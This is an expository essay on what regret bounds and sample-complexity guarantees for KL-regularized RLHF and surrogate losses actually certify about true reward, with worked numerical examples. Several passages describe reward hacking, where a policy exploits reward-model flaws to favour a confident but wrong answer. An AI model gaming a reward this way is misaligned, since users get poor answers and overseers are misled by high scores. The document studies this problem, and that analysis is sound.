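# What a formal guarantee certifies when its benchmark is a surrogate objective

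## What a performance guarantee says

A performance guarantee is a theorem stating that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a learning algorithm does nearly as well as some benchmark on some measure of success. Such theorems are common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace the simplest version of this learning problem to work on clinical trials in 1952, where every patient on the worse treatment counted as a loss. Researchers now prove similar results for methods that train language models on human preferences and methods that try to keep a system within safety limits while it learns.

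A performance guarantee usually measures success by a surrogate objective, a number that a proof can use in place of what people want, such as answers that are helpful and true or a car that does not hit anyone. The quantity people care about is the true reward, which the learning system cannot observe directly. How much the guarantee establishes about the true reward depends on the objective it measures, its benchmark, its assumptions and the way it adds up losses. Two papers can both report "logarithmic regret" and differ on all four.

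### Policies, rewards and regret

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. "On below 70, off otherwise" is a policy, and its value is the total reward it earns on average. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. The model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response.

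The thermostat's problem is a Markov decision process, a sequence of situations in which the probabilities for the next situation depend only on the current one and the action taken. Preference training usually involves no such sequence. As Lambert explains, the prompts come from a dataset and a response does not determine the next prompt, so each response is a single decision with a single reward. Theorists call this a contextual bandit. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) restores the sequence by treating each word fragment as an action and the text so far as the situation.

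Two related problems add safety requirements. In constrained reinforcement learning, the goal is to find the policy with the highest reward among those that keep certain other expected totals, such as a score for staying on the road, above fixed thresholds. Safe exploration means learning about an unknown environment without taking unsafe actions. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that this is impossible without further assumptions, because nobody can know that an untried action is unsafe.

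Regret is the benchmark's value minus the learner's value, for one decision or summed over many, so it depends on the benchmark as much as on the learner. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are warm, and a thermostat scores 1 for heating on a cold day or staying off on a warm one, and 0 otherwise. A thermostat that is stuck on averages 0.5 a day. The best fixed setting, always on or always off, also averages 0.5, so the regret against that benchmark is zero, even after a thousand days. The best rule that responds to the temperature scores 1 every day, so the regret against that benchmark after a thousand days is 500, half the maximum possible score.

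### How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. This is the reference policy, written π_ref. People then compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. From these comparisons the developers fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

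P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 means winning 73 percent of comparisons, and a lead of 2 means 88 percent. Developers choose the r under which the recorded choices are most likely. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change these percentages, and comparisons alone cannot show whether all the responses to a prompt are good or all are poor. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call the model "correctly specified" when the population's preferences follow this formula for some r, which many of the proofs assume.

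The last step changes the policy so that it scores well. The standard objective is

average of r(x, y) under π − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is a penalty for departing from the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the new one favours responses that the reference policy almost never gives. A large η makes the penalty weak. Notation varies. Lambert writes β for the weight of the penalty, as do Zhong and colleagues, so their β is 1/η. The survey by Halpern and colleagues uses β for η itself. The policy that maximizes the whole expression is the regularized optimum.

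Developers include the penalty because the learned reward is only a proxy. Zhong and colleagues observe that optimizing it alone usually ends in reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in the reward model to get high scores for poor responses. But the penalty is no longer universal. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale training runs for reasoning that succeeded without it. RLHF is also only one stage of the training that now follows a model's initial training on text. Lambert describes recipes that combine it with imitation of good answers and with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A theorem about the penalized objective therefore applies, at best, to one stage of training, and only where that stage uses the penalty.

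### One theorem, taken apart

A result by Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, contains all four parts in a compact form. In each of T rounds a prompt x arrives, the current policy π_t draws a response a, and the learner receives a noisy score for it. The algorithm fits a reward function to all the scores so far. It then adds a bonus to responses about which the data leave doubt, which encourages the learner to try them, and moves to the policy that is best for these inflated scores after the KL penalty. The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

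Σ_t [J(π*) − J(π_t)] ≤ C · η · d · log(N·T/δ).

Here N is the number of reward functions the learner considers, C is a constant, and d is the eluder dimension, which measures roughly how often new data can still contradict the learner's predictions.

The objective is J(π), the average reward minus the KL penalty. A small total on the left means that the policies did well on J, but not necessarily on reward. Ji and colleagues make the same point about the bandit version, a choice among K options with no prompt. When the penalty is strong, an algorithm with logarithmic regret on J need not have the best possible regret on reward alone. The speed of learning also depends on the objective. They prove that the same algorithm's regret over T rounds grows roughly like (log T)² when η is below √(T/K), and like √(KT) when η is above it. With 10 options and 100,000 rounds, the change occurs at η =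 100.

The benchmark is π*, the policy that maximizes J. Pairing an objective with its own maximizer is natural but not required. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes settings in which one wants to compete with the KL-regularized policy but cares only about the unregularized cost, and it defines a separate regret for them. This regret can be negative, because a learner that drifts further from the reference policy than the benchmark does may well have a lower unregularized cost.

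The main assumption is realizability, meaning that the reward function R* that generates the scores is one of the N candidates. The proof also needs prompts from a fixed distribution and noise that averages to zero. The noise condition may matter most to anyone interested in the true reward, because it makes R* whatever the scores average out to. If the scores come from a flawed reward model, the theorem holds for the flawed reward. The theorem also assumes that the learner receives scores, whereas RLHF collects comparisons. Zhao and colleagues expect their results to extend readily to comparisons, but the extension may weaken the bound. For one algorithm that learns from comparisons, Ji and colleagues list a bound with an extra factor of e^(2η). Both bounds are "logarithmic in T", but the extra factor is about 7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 5.

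Guarantees that differ in their benchmark often differ in their assumptions too. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) applies two criteria to the same fitted reward. The first is regret on J, which reaches zero only when the whole distribution over responses matches the regularized optimum. The second, which Kang calls temperature-zero regret, is the reward lost by always giving the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. If a fitted reward ranks the right response first but induces the wrong probabilities, temperature-zero regret is zero while regret on J is positive. Known bounds on the first criterion grow with log T, whereas Kang proves that total temperature-zero regret stays below a constant however long learning continues.

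To get that improvement, the proof assumes that for every candidate reward, and for essentially every prompt, a single best response beats all the others by some minimum margin. Kang defends this as a restriction to differences that users would notice. The assumption seems demanding for language. Halpern and colleagues stress that the responses a model generates typically include many near-copies of the same answer, and a near-copy of the best response is almost as good. So the stronger theorem probably holds for a short list of distinct answers, but it is much less clear that it holds for everything a model might write.

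### Adding up the losses

The left side of the theorem by Zhao and colleagues is a sum, so it doesn't show how the losses are spread. A total regret of 10 over 100 decisions could come from ten complete failures and ninety perfect decisions, or from a loss of 0.1 on every decision. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) give a medical example in which a regret bound does not distinguish rare severe complications from frequent mild side effects. They compare the main ways of summarizing losses across episodes, writing Δ_k for the gap in performance between the best policy and the learner's policy in episode k. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

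| Account | What the bound limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | The sum of the Δ_k, averaged over possible runs | How losses spread over episodes; how bad an unlucky run can be |
| High-probability regret | The sum of the Δ_k, except with probability δ | How losses spread over episodes; everything in the excepted runs |
| (ε, δ)-PAC | The number of episodes with Δ_k above one chosen ε, except with probability δ | A loss just under ε in every episode, forever |
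| Uniform-PAC | The same number for every ε at once, except with probability δ | When the bad episodes come; everything in the excepted runs |

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than T, even with only two options and yes-or-no rewards. To keep expected regret low on every such problem, a learner must keep trying the option that looks worse, but a PAC bound requires mistakes of a given size to stop eventually. They also show that an algorithm with an excellent high-probability bound can have terrible expected regret, because the bound doesn't limit regret in the runs where it fails, which can occur with probability up to δ. They propose a guarantee called Uniform-PAC and give an algorithm that achieves it. Uniform-PAC implies both a PAC bound and a high-probability regret bound, and it ensures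 that the learner converges to the best policy except with probability δ. Most work on RLHF nevertheless reports regret or sample complexity, so it usually doesn't establish how the losses are spread.

Guarantees for constrained problems also differ in whether a very safe episode can offset an unsafe one (weak violation) or not (strong violation).

The probability δ covers randomness within a run, which comes from the prompts, the policy's sampled responses and the noise. It does not cover the possibility that the assumptions are false. If the reward that generates the scores lies outside the learner's class, the theorem behind a 99 percent guarantee does not apply, and the probability of a good result is unknown.

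### From a running total to one policy

Regret describes a whole learning run, with a new policy in each round, but a developer releases one model. Zhao and colleagues include a standard lemma that converts a bound on total regret into a bound for a single policy. Suppose the total regret after T rounds is at most c · log T, and the developer releases one of the T policies, chosen uniformly at random. Its expected gap to the benchmark is the average of the T gaps, which is at most c · (log T)/T.

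With c = 10, total regret is at most about 69 after a thousand rounds, so the average gap is at most about 0.069. After ten thousand rounds, the limits are about 92 for the total and 0.0092 for the average. The bound on the chosen policy therefore improves even as the total rises. The sample complexity is the number of rounds or samples needed to bring the gap down to a target ε. For logarithmic regret, it is proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For regret that grows like √T, it is proportional to 1/ε², so making the target ten times stricter takes about a hundred times as much data instead of about ten.

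The result applies to a policy drawn at random from the run. No policy can score higher on J than the maximizer of J, so every gap is at least zero, and an average gap of 0.0092 means the drawn policy has at most about a 9 percent chance of trailing the maximizer by more than 0.1. The bound on the total does not imply anything comparable about the last policy, which Lambert says is often the one developers release. In the constrained methods that Müller and colleagues study, the policies converge on average while individual policies keep swinging between safe and unsafe, so a guarantee for the last policy needs its own proof. Converting the bound for the whole run into a bound for one policy also does not change the objective, which is still J.

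### Three responses to one prompt

A small example helps compare benchmarks. A model can give three responses to a single prompt. Response A is adequate, and the reference policy gives it nine times out of ten. Response B is better but less common. Response C is rare and worthless, but the reward model gives it the highest score. It could be, for example, a confident, well-formatted answer that is wrong.

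| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The training algorithm has access to the reference probabilities and the learned rewards, but not to the true rewards. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.54, and the best response, B, has a true reward of 1.

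## The gap between the objective in the theorem and the true reward

A learner choosing among responses A, B and C can do almost perfectly by the learned reward and still lose most of the true reward. To see where the loss comes from, write V(π) for a policy's average true reward and S(π) for its value on the surrogate objective. Let π° be the policy with the highest true reward, b the theorem's benchmark and π̂ the learner's policy. The true loss is V(π°) − V(π̂). Adding and subtracting V(b), S(b) and S(π̂) gives

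V(π°) − V(π̂) = [V(π°) − V(b)] + [V(b) − S(b)] + [S(b) − S(π̂)] + [S(π̂) − V(π̂)].

This is only arithmetic, so it holds for every benchmark and every surrogate, including the penalized objective J.

Suppose a theorem measures success by the learned reward, and the learner is the KL-penalized policy for that reward at η = 20. This policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.003, 0.141 and 0.855. Its average learned reward is 0.97 and its average true reward is 0.14. The table splits the policy's true loss for two possible benchmarks, C and B. C has the highest learned reward, and B has the highest true reward.

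| Term | Formula | Benchmark C | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's shortfall | V(π°) − V(b) | 1 | 0 |
| Undervaluation of the benchmark | V(b) − S(b) | −1 | 0.2 |
| Surrogate regret | S(b) − S(π̂) | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Overvaluation of the learner | S(π̂) − V(π̂) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| True loss | V(π°) − V(π̂) | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A regret theorem bounds only the surrogate regret. With response C as the benchmark, the certified loss is 0.03, but the true loss is 0.86. Using B, the truly best response, as the benchmark does not help, because the learner scores higher than B on the learned reward and its regret becomes negative.

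Some bounds split a policy's suboptimality into more terms but still don't bound the gap between the theorem's objective and the true reward. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) divides suboptimality into concentration, optimization and generalization errors. The generalization error is the difference between a policy's performance on the training prompts and its expected performance on all prompts. Training on more prompts should shrink this error, but it would not change which responses the reward model overvalues.

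Only the sum of the two valuation terms matters. Adding 10 to every learned reward would leave the fit to the comparisons unchanged. With benchmark C, it would make the undervaluation −11 and the overvaluation 10.83, but their sum would stay the same.

### Bounding the other terms

If the benchmark maximizes the surrogate, then S(b) is at least S(π°), and the identity yields an inequality:

true loss ≤ surrogate regret + [V(π°) − S(π°)] + [S(π̂) − V(π̂)].

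In the example, the right side of the inequality is 0.03 + 0.2 + 0.83 = 1.06. The inequality requires knowing the surrogate's error at only two policies, the true optimum and the learner's.

The loss from optimizing a surrogate can be bounded when the surrogate's error has a known form. Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, study policies that decide which medical measurement to take next, such as a spinal fluid test for a patient at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Their surrogate penalizes all remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis, while their target penalizes only the part that more historical data would not remove. The difference is exactly the uncertainty due to scarce data, which a Bayesian model can estimate. On the target, the policy that is best for the surrogate therefore does worse than the policy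 that is best for the target by at most the extra scarce-data uncertainty that the latter leaves. This loss arises only when the policy that is best for the target relies on tests that the historical records rarely contain.

There is no such formula for the errors of a reward model. An alternative is to require a small error for every policy. If V and S never differ by more than ε, the true loss is at most the surrogate regret plus 2ε. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) aims to minimize the largest gap between true and proxy value, first for simulators and then, by analogy, for reward models. It also notes that in RLHF this error is unknown and that measuring it requires human feedback.

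In the example, response C makes ε equal to 1, so the uniform bound is useless. Yet the reference policy averages 0.54 on true reward and 0.532 on learned reward, so a developer who checked the reward model on that policy's ordinary output would find almost nothing wrong. Some transfer bounds do use this kind of agreement, measured by the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, but they must also limit how far the learner departs from that policy.

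The KL penalty discourages such departures. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it a last-resort hedge, since it limits the damage from a flawed proxy without correcting the proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the flaw by writing the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of a response and s is a spurious component. This reward overvalues the learner by (1 − α) times the average of s − q over the learner's own responses. Optimization favours high s as well as high q, so the average can grow during training. The paper also constructs a two-point example in which a reward that seemed to predict acceptability during training makes truly acceptable responses rarer after RLHF.

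### Classification, where a surrogate bound transfers

In classification, a small loss on the surrogate does imply a small loss on the target. The task is to predict a label Y, either +1 or −1, from data x, using the sign of a score f(x). The target is the error rate R(f), the probability that the sign is wrong. Minimizing the error rate directly is computationally intractable for many classes of functions, so algorithms instead minimize the average of a surrogate loss φ(Y·f(x)), which is typically low when the score has the right sign and is far from zero.

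Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved that for every nonnegative loss φ, every function f and every distribution of the data,

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ.

Here R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss, R* and R*_φ are the lowest values any function can reach, and ψ depends only on φ. The inequality is informative when φ is calibrated, meaning that wherever one label is more likely than the other, every score with the wrong sign has an average loss at least some fixed amount above the minimum. ψ is then zero only at zero, so as the average surrogate loss approaches its minimum, the error rate must approach its own minimum.

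The exponential loss e^(−Y·f(x)), which the AdaBoost algorithm uses, shows how the proof works. Suppose that at some x the label is +1 with probability 0.8. A score of a has an average loss of 0.8e^(−a) + 0.2e^a, which reaches its minimum of 0.8 at a ≈ 0.69. The loss at a = 0 is 1, and every negative score does worse. A wrong sign therefore adds at least 0.2 to the surrogate loss, while it adds 0.6 to the error rate, which rises from 20 to 80 percent. In general, if a wrong sign adds θ to the error rate at x, it adds at least

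ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²)

to the surrogate loss there. Because ψ is convex, the inequality survives averaging over all x.

An excess surrogate loss of 0.02 thus limits the excess error rate to about 0.20, and an excess of 0.0002 limits it to about 0.02. Reducing the excess surrogate loss a hundredfold tightens the bound only tenfold. Zhong (2025) proves in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that this square-root relation is typical of smooth losses. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Y·f(x)), is not smooth and gives a tighter bound. Its ψ(θ) is θ, so an excess surrogate loss of 0.02 limits the excess error rate to 0.02.

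Calibration is easy to check for convex losses, since Bartlett and colleagues show that it holds exactly when the loss is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. But a reasonable-looking loss can fail this test. One of their examples equals e^(−2a) for a ≤ 0 and e^(−a) for a > 0, which is convex and decreasing but has a kink at zero. When the label is +1 with probability 0.6, the score that minimises the expected loss is exactly zero, which favours neither label.

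### Restricted classes

Bartlett and colleagues assume that the learner can choose any function. If the choice is restricted to a smaller class, calibration may not be enough. Suppose 100 cases fall into three groups, and a rule that predicts +1 for some x must also predict +1 for every larger x. Lenders might want such a rule for credit ratings.

| x | Cases | Cases labelled +1 | Extra errors if the rule picks the less common label | Extra exponential loss, at least |
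|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 15 | 20 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 30 | 27 | 24 | 12.0 |

The best unrestricted rule predicts +1 at 0, −1 at 1 and +1 at 2, which the restriction forbids. The best permitted rule predicts −1 at 0 instead and makes 16 extra errors. Minimizing the exponential loss leads to a different rule, which predicts +1 everywhere, because being wrong at 1 adds 4.2 to the loss while being wrong at 0 adds 8. This rule makes 20 extra errors, however much data the learner has. The exponential loss favors it because it gives disproportionate weight to groups whose labels are nearly unanimous. Under the hinge loss, being wrong at 0 would add 16 and being wrong at 1 would add 20, exactly as with the error rate.

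*Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov, 2021) gives an example with the same pattern and proves two general results. Minimizing a calibrated surrogate is guaranteed to reach the lowest possible error rate if and only if some rule in the restricted class achieves it. Otherwise, only hinge losses are guaranteed to lead to the best rule in the class, and only if the restriction applies to the predicted labels alone. If the score must also have a particular form, such as a linear function of x, even hinge losses can lead to a worse rule.

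H-consistency bounds, which Mehryar Mohri and co-authors developed, take the restriction into account. H is the class of functions the learner searches, and both sides of the inequality use the best values within it:

R(h) − R*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(R_φ(h) − R*_φ(H) + M_φ(H)).

Γ is a nondecreasing function that depends on the loss and the class. Zhong derives it for linear functions and for neural networks with one hidden layer, among others. The inequality applies to the imperfect minimizers that algorithms find from finite data, whereas older consistency results describe only the limit of perfect minimization.

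The M terms are minimizability gaps. Each is the best average loss within the class, minus the average loss from choosing the best function in the class separately for every x. In the example, M(H) is 0.16. The class allows either label at any single x and forbids only certain combinations, so choosing separately would avoid all 16 extra errors. The corresponding gap for the exponential loss is 0.042. For the rule that minimizes this loss, Γ(0.042) is about 0.286, so the bound limits the rule's error rate to at most 0.286 − 0.16 = 0.126 above the best permitted one. The actual excess is 0.04.

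The H-consistency bound therefore still holds for the restricted class, and in this case it is informative. But it does not guarantee that minimizing the surrogate will produce the best permitted rule. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) notes that the gaps are zero when, for example, the problem is realizable, and the bound then goes to zero with the surrogate excess. Otherwise the gap depends on the unknown distribution of the data, and Zhong calls it something "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize."

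### From labels to comparisons

The same theory applies to rankings. The target is the ranking error, the share of comparisons that the scores put in the wrong order, and the usual surrogate is the logistic loss. Developers minimize this loss when they fit a Bradley–Terry reward model and when they use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Mohri and Zhong (2026) conclude in *Mind the Gap* that, for the function classes typical of neural networks, a low logistic loss does not generally imply a low ranking error.

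Their proof uses a single pair of responses to which the model can only assign nearly equal scores. Suppose that people always prefer the second response, and that no function in the class can separate the two scores by more than 0.01. A function that scores them equally has a logistic loss of 0.693, and the best achievable loss is about 0.688. The excess loss is only 0.005, but if ties go to the first response, the ranking is wrong every time. As the maximum separation shrinks, the excess loss approaches zero while the ranking error stays at 100 percent. Therefore, no bound that covers every distribution can guarantee an excess ranking error below 1.

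Picking the wrong response seems to harm the user less when the two responses mean the same thing. It matters more when the model treats them as similar but they differ in substance, such as two answers that recommend different doses of a drug.

Mohri and Zhong show that a margin restores the guarantee. If every function in the class separates every pair by at least γ, then, apart from the gap terms, the excess ranking error is at most the excess logistic loss divided by βγ, where β is a scaling constant in the loss. A continuous model usually cannot meet this condition, because if it scores one response higher for some prompts and the other higher for others, the difference in scores must pass through zero somewhere in between. So they build the margin into the loss and accept an extra error term for the part of the margin that the model cannot reach. The problem also disappears on a finite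 set of pairs with consistent, noise-free labels, if the model can rank all of them correctly and scale up its scores without limit.

### When nobody labels the target

All these bounds assume that the data carry labels for the true target. In Bartlett and colleagues' inequality, the same label Y enters both the error rate and the surrogate loss, so the surrogate changes how heavily each mistake counts without changing what a mistake is. Anyone can check the result by counting errors on new labelled examples. The assumption also holds in Mohri and Zhong's work, where the labels are people's choices and the target is agreement with those choices.

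It fails when the target is the true reward and the labels record only choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which an annotator compares two answers to a question about who is president of South Africa. One answer names Jacob Zuma. The other, which the annotator prefers, names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent sources. The label does not show whether the annotator preferred that answer for its accuracy, its length or its cautious tone, so a reward model that valued any one of these would fit the comparison.

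Theorists can close this gap by assuming that people's choices depend on the true reward. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove bounds on the loss in true reward itself. They assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that it generates people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model. Under these assumptions, every comparison gives noisy information about the true reward.

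Even under this assumption, a reward estimate that fits the comparisons well can still produce a poor policy. Zhu and colleagues show that the standard estimate of the reward converges, but in a measure of distance that gives little weight to errors the comparisons rarely test. They construct problems in which the policy that maximizes the estimated reward has an expected true loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. This policy has no surrogate regret, so all of its loss comes from errors in the estimate. A pessimistic method instead marks down responses that the data barely cover. If the data cover the best responses well enough, its true loss shrinks roughly like √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons.

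Without the assumption, no method can guarantee a small true loss from comparisons alone. Suppose that annotators choose among A, B and C as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the learned rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. These may be the true rewards, or confident formatting may have swayed the annotators and the true rewards may be 0.5, 1 and 0. The annotators' choices have the same probabilities either way, so comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases. If the annotators are accurate, always giving C loses nothing and always giving B loses 0.2; if they were swayed, C loses 1 and B loses nothing. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss gives B with probability 5/6 and C otherwise, for an expected loss of 1/6 in both cases.

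More comparisons from the same annotators would not change this, but one reliable check of C's answer would show whether it is correct. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* treats new human feedback as a sample of the reward model's error. That works only if the people giving the feedback do not share the annotators' mistake.

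## The regularized optimum

Most recent theorems about KL-penalized training assume that labels are not misleading, so the learner's feedback is noisy but reflects the true reward. They compare the learner's policy with the regularized optimum, which is the policy that maximizes J, the average reward minus the KL penalty.

### A formula for the optimum

For a single prompt, the regularized optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(η·reward) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

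π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(η·r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · e^(η·r(y)).

In the example with responses A, B and C, the true rewards and η = 5 give weights of 0.9 · e^2.5 ≈ 10.96 for A, 0.09 · e^5 ≈ 13.36 for B and 0.01 for C, so Z ≈ 24.33. The optimum therefore gives A 45.1 percent of the time, B 54.9 percent and C 0.04 percent. The reference policy gives A ten times as often as B, but B's extra half point of reward multiplies its odds relative to A by e^2.5, or about 12, which puts it slightly ahead.

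To prove that this policy maximizes J, solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = (1/η) · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + (1/η) · log Z.

Substituting this into J makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = (1/η) · log Z − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, and the regret of any other policy is

J(π*) − J(π) = KL(π ‖ π*)/η.

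With many prompts, both sides become averages over them. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses a version for sequences of decisions, in which the divergences add up along the learner's own path.

Regret on J thus measures how far a policy is from one particular distribution, π*, and a policy can be far from π* because it earns more true reward. In the example, π* scores 0.638 on J. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so its score is its true reward, 0.54. Always giving B, the best answer, earns the highest possible true reward, 1, but incurs a penalty of log(1/0.09)/5 ≈ 0.482 and scores only 0.518. Its regret is 0.120, higher than the untrained reference policy's 0.098.

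### Why regret on J falls quickly

Suppose the learner's estimate of each reward is off by a small error e(y), and it plays the regularized optimum for its estimates. The identity then gives

regret on J ≈ (η/2) · Var(e),

where the variance is over responses drawn from π*. Overestimating B by 0.1 in the example costs 0.0058. Overestimating it by 0.01 costs about 0.00006, nearly a hundred times less.

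The error in an average of n noisy scores typically shrinks like 1/√n, so its square shrinks like 1/n. If each round's loss is proportional to the squared error, the total loss grows like log T, because it follows the sum of 1/t, which is about 9.8 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward has a loss proportional to the error itself. Its total follows the sum of 1/√t, which is about 198 over the same rounds and grows like √T. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1 and the errors are just large enough to reverse their order, this learner loses the full 0.1. The regularized optimum has no such jumps, because a small error in the rewards shifts its probabilities only slightly.

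This sketch leaves out exploration, which the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues encourages by adding a bonus to the estimated rewards of uncertain responses. Earlier analyses bounded each round's regret by a multiple of that bonus, which gave total regret of about √T. They dropped a term that compares the benchmark with the learner on the inflated rewards. Dropping the term is valid because it is never positive, but doing so loosens the bound. Zhao and colleagues keep it and get a bound of η times the squared error of the inflated rewards. The eluder dimension limits the sum of the squared bonuses, so total regret is of order η · log T. The argument needs realizability, because the bonus has to lift the estimate above the true reward for every response.

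Penalties other than KL allow equally fast learning. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers preferences that may be cyclic, where people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function fits such preferences, so the benchmark is an equilibrium of a penalized game between two policies. Lee and colleagues prove that for any strongly convex penalty (one that curves upward at least as steeply as some parabola), the learner's gap to this equilibrium is at most a multiple of its squared estimation error. Total regret then grows like (log T)², provided the features of the available responses vary enough. Without strong convexity, their proof yields only a bound proportional to the unsquared error.

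The penalty's curvature also affects how quickly regret falls with more data. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies learning from a fixed dataset under penalties whose curvature is at least α. The number of samples needed to bring regret on the penalized objective down to ε is proportional to η/(αε), with a matching lower bound, so doubling the curvature halves the data requirement. If a flatter penalty grew like the fourth power of the distance from the optimum, a reward error of size e would cause a loss of about e^(4/3), and with n samples that loss would shrink like n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n.

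Forward KL, which swaps the two policies to give KL(π_ref ‖ π), is a harder case because it is not strongly convex. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji et al., 2026) still proves that about 1/ε samples suffice when the ratio π*/π_ref is bounded. Its bound for small problems grows with the square of the largest ratio. The penalty's curvature falls with the square of the same ratio, so the result seems to fit the same explanation.

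Changing the penalty also changes the optimum. In the example at η = 5, the forward-KL optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of about 34, 66 and 0.2 percent. Its average true reward is 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the optimum under the usual penalty. Two theorems can therefore have the same η, reward and rate but certify closeness to different policies.

### Converting back to true reward

A bound on J does imply something about the true reward. Let a* be the best response to a prompt. Always giving a* scores r(a*) − log(1/π_ref(a*))/η on J, and π* scores at least as much. The penalty is never negative, so a policy's true reward V(π) is at least its value on J. Together these facts give, for the learner's policy π_t in round t,

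r(a*) − V(π_t) ≤ [J(π*) − J(π_t)] + log(1/π_ref(a*))/η.

When the learner matches the benchmark exactly, the bracket is zero and the last term limits the benchmark's own shortfall.

| η | Probability of B under π* | Average true reward | Shortfall from the best response | Limit on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.774 | 0.226 | 0.482 |
| 20 | 0.9995 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.120 |

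Summing over T rounds, the total loss of true reward is at most of order

η · log T + (T/η) · log(1/π_ref(a*)).

For a fixed η, the second term grows in proportion to T. At η = 5, a learner that played π* from the first round would always have zero regret on J, but it would lose about 2,257 units of true reward over 10,000 rounds.

A weaker penalty reduces the second term and increases the first. If the first term's constant is 1, the best compromise for 10,000 rounds is η ≈ 51, which limits the total loss to about 940. For a million rounds, it is η ≈ 418, with a limit of about 11,500. The limit grows about twelvefold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, which is the √T rate again, apart from a logarithmic factor.

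A better conversion could not avoid this, because in the worst case no algorithm for choosing among K options can keep its regret on reward below the order of √(KT). The compromise also needs an η of roughly √T, and Ji and colleagues found that regret on J itself stops being logarithmic once η reaches about √(T/K). So a penalty weak enough to make the benchmark nearly optimal is also about weak enough to remove the logarithmic rate.

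The same trade-off appears when the goal is a single good policy. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that some problems require at least min(η/ε, 1/ε²) samples to reach regret ε on J, up to constants and a factor for the size of the reward class. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 5,000 samples at η = 5 and rises to its maximum of a million at η = 1,000. In the three-response example, guaranteeing that the benchmark itself falls short by at most 0.001 takes an η of about 2,400 by the inequality above. This is well above 1,000, so the penalty no longer reduces the number of samples required.

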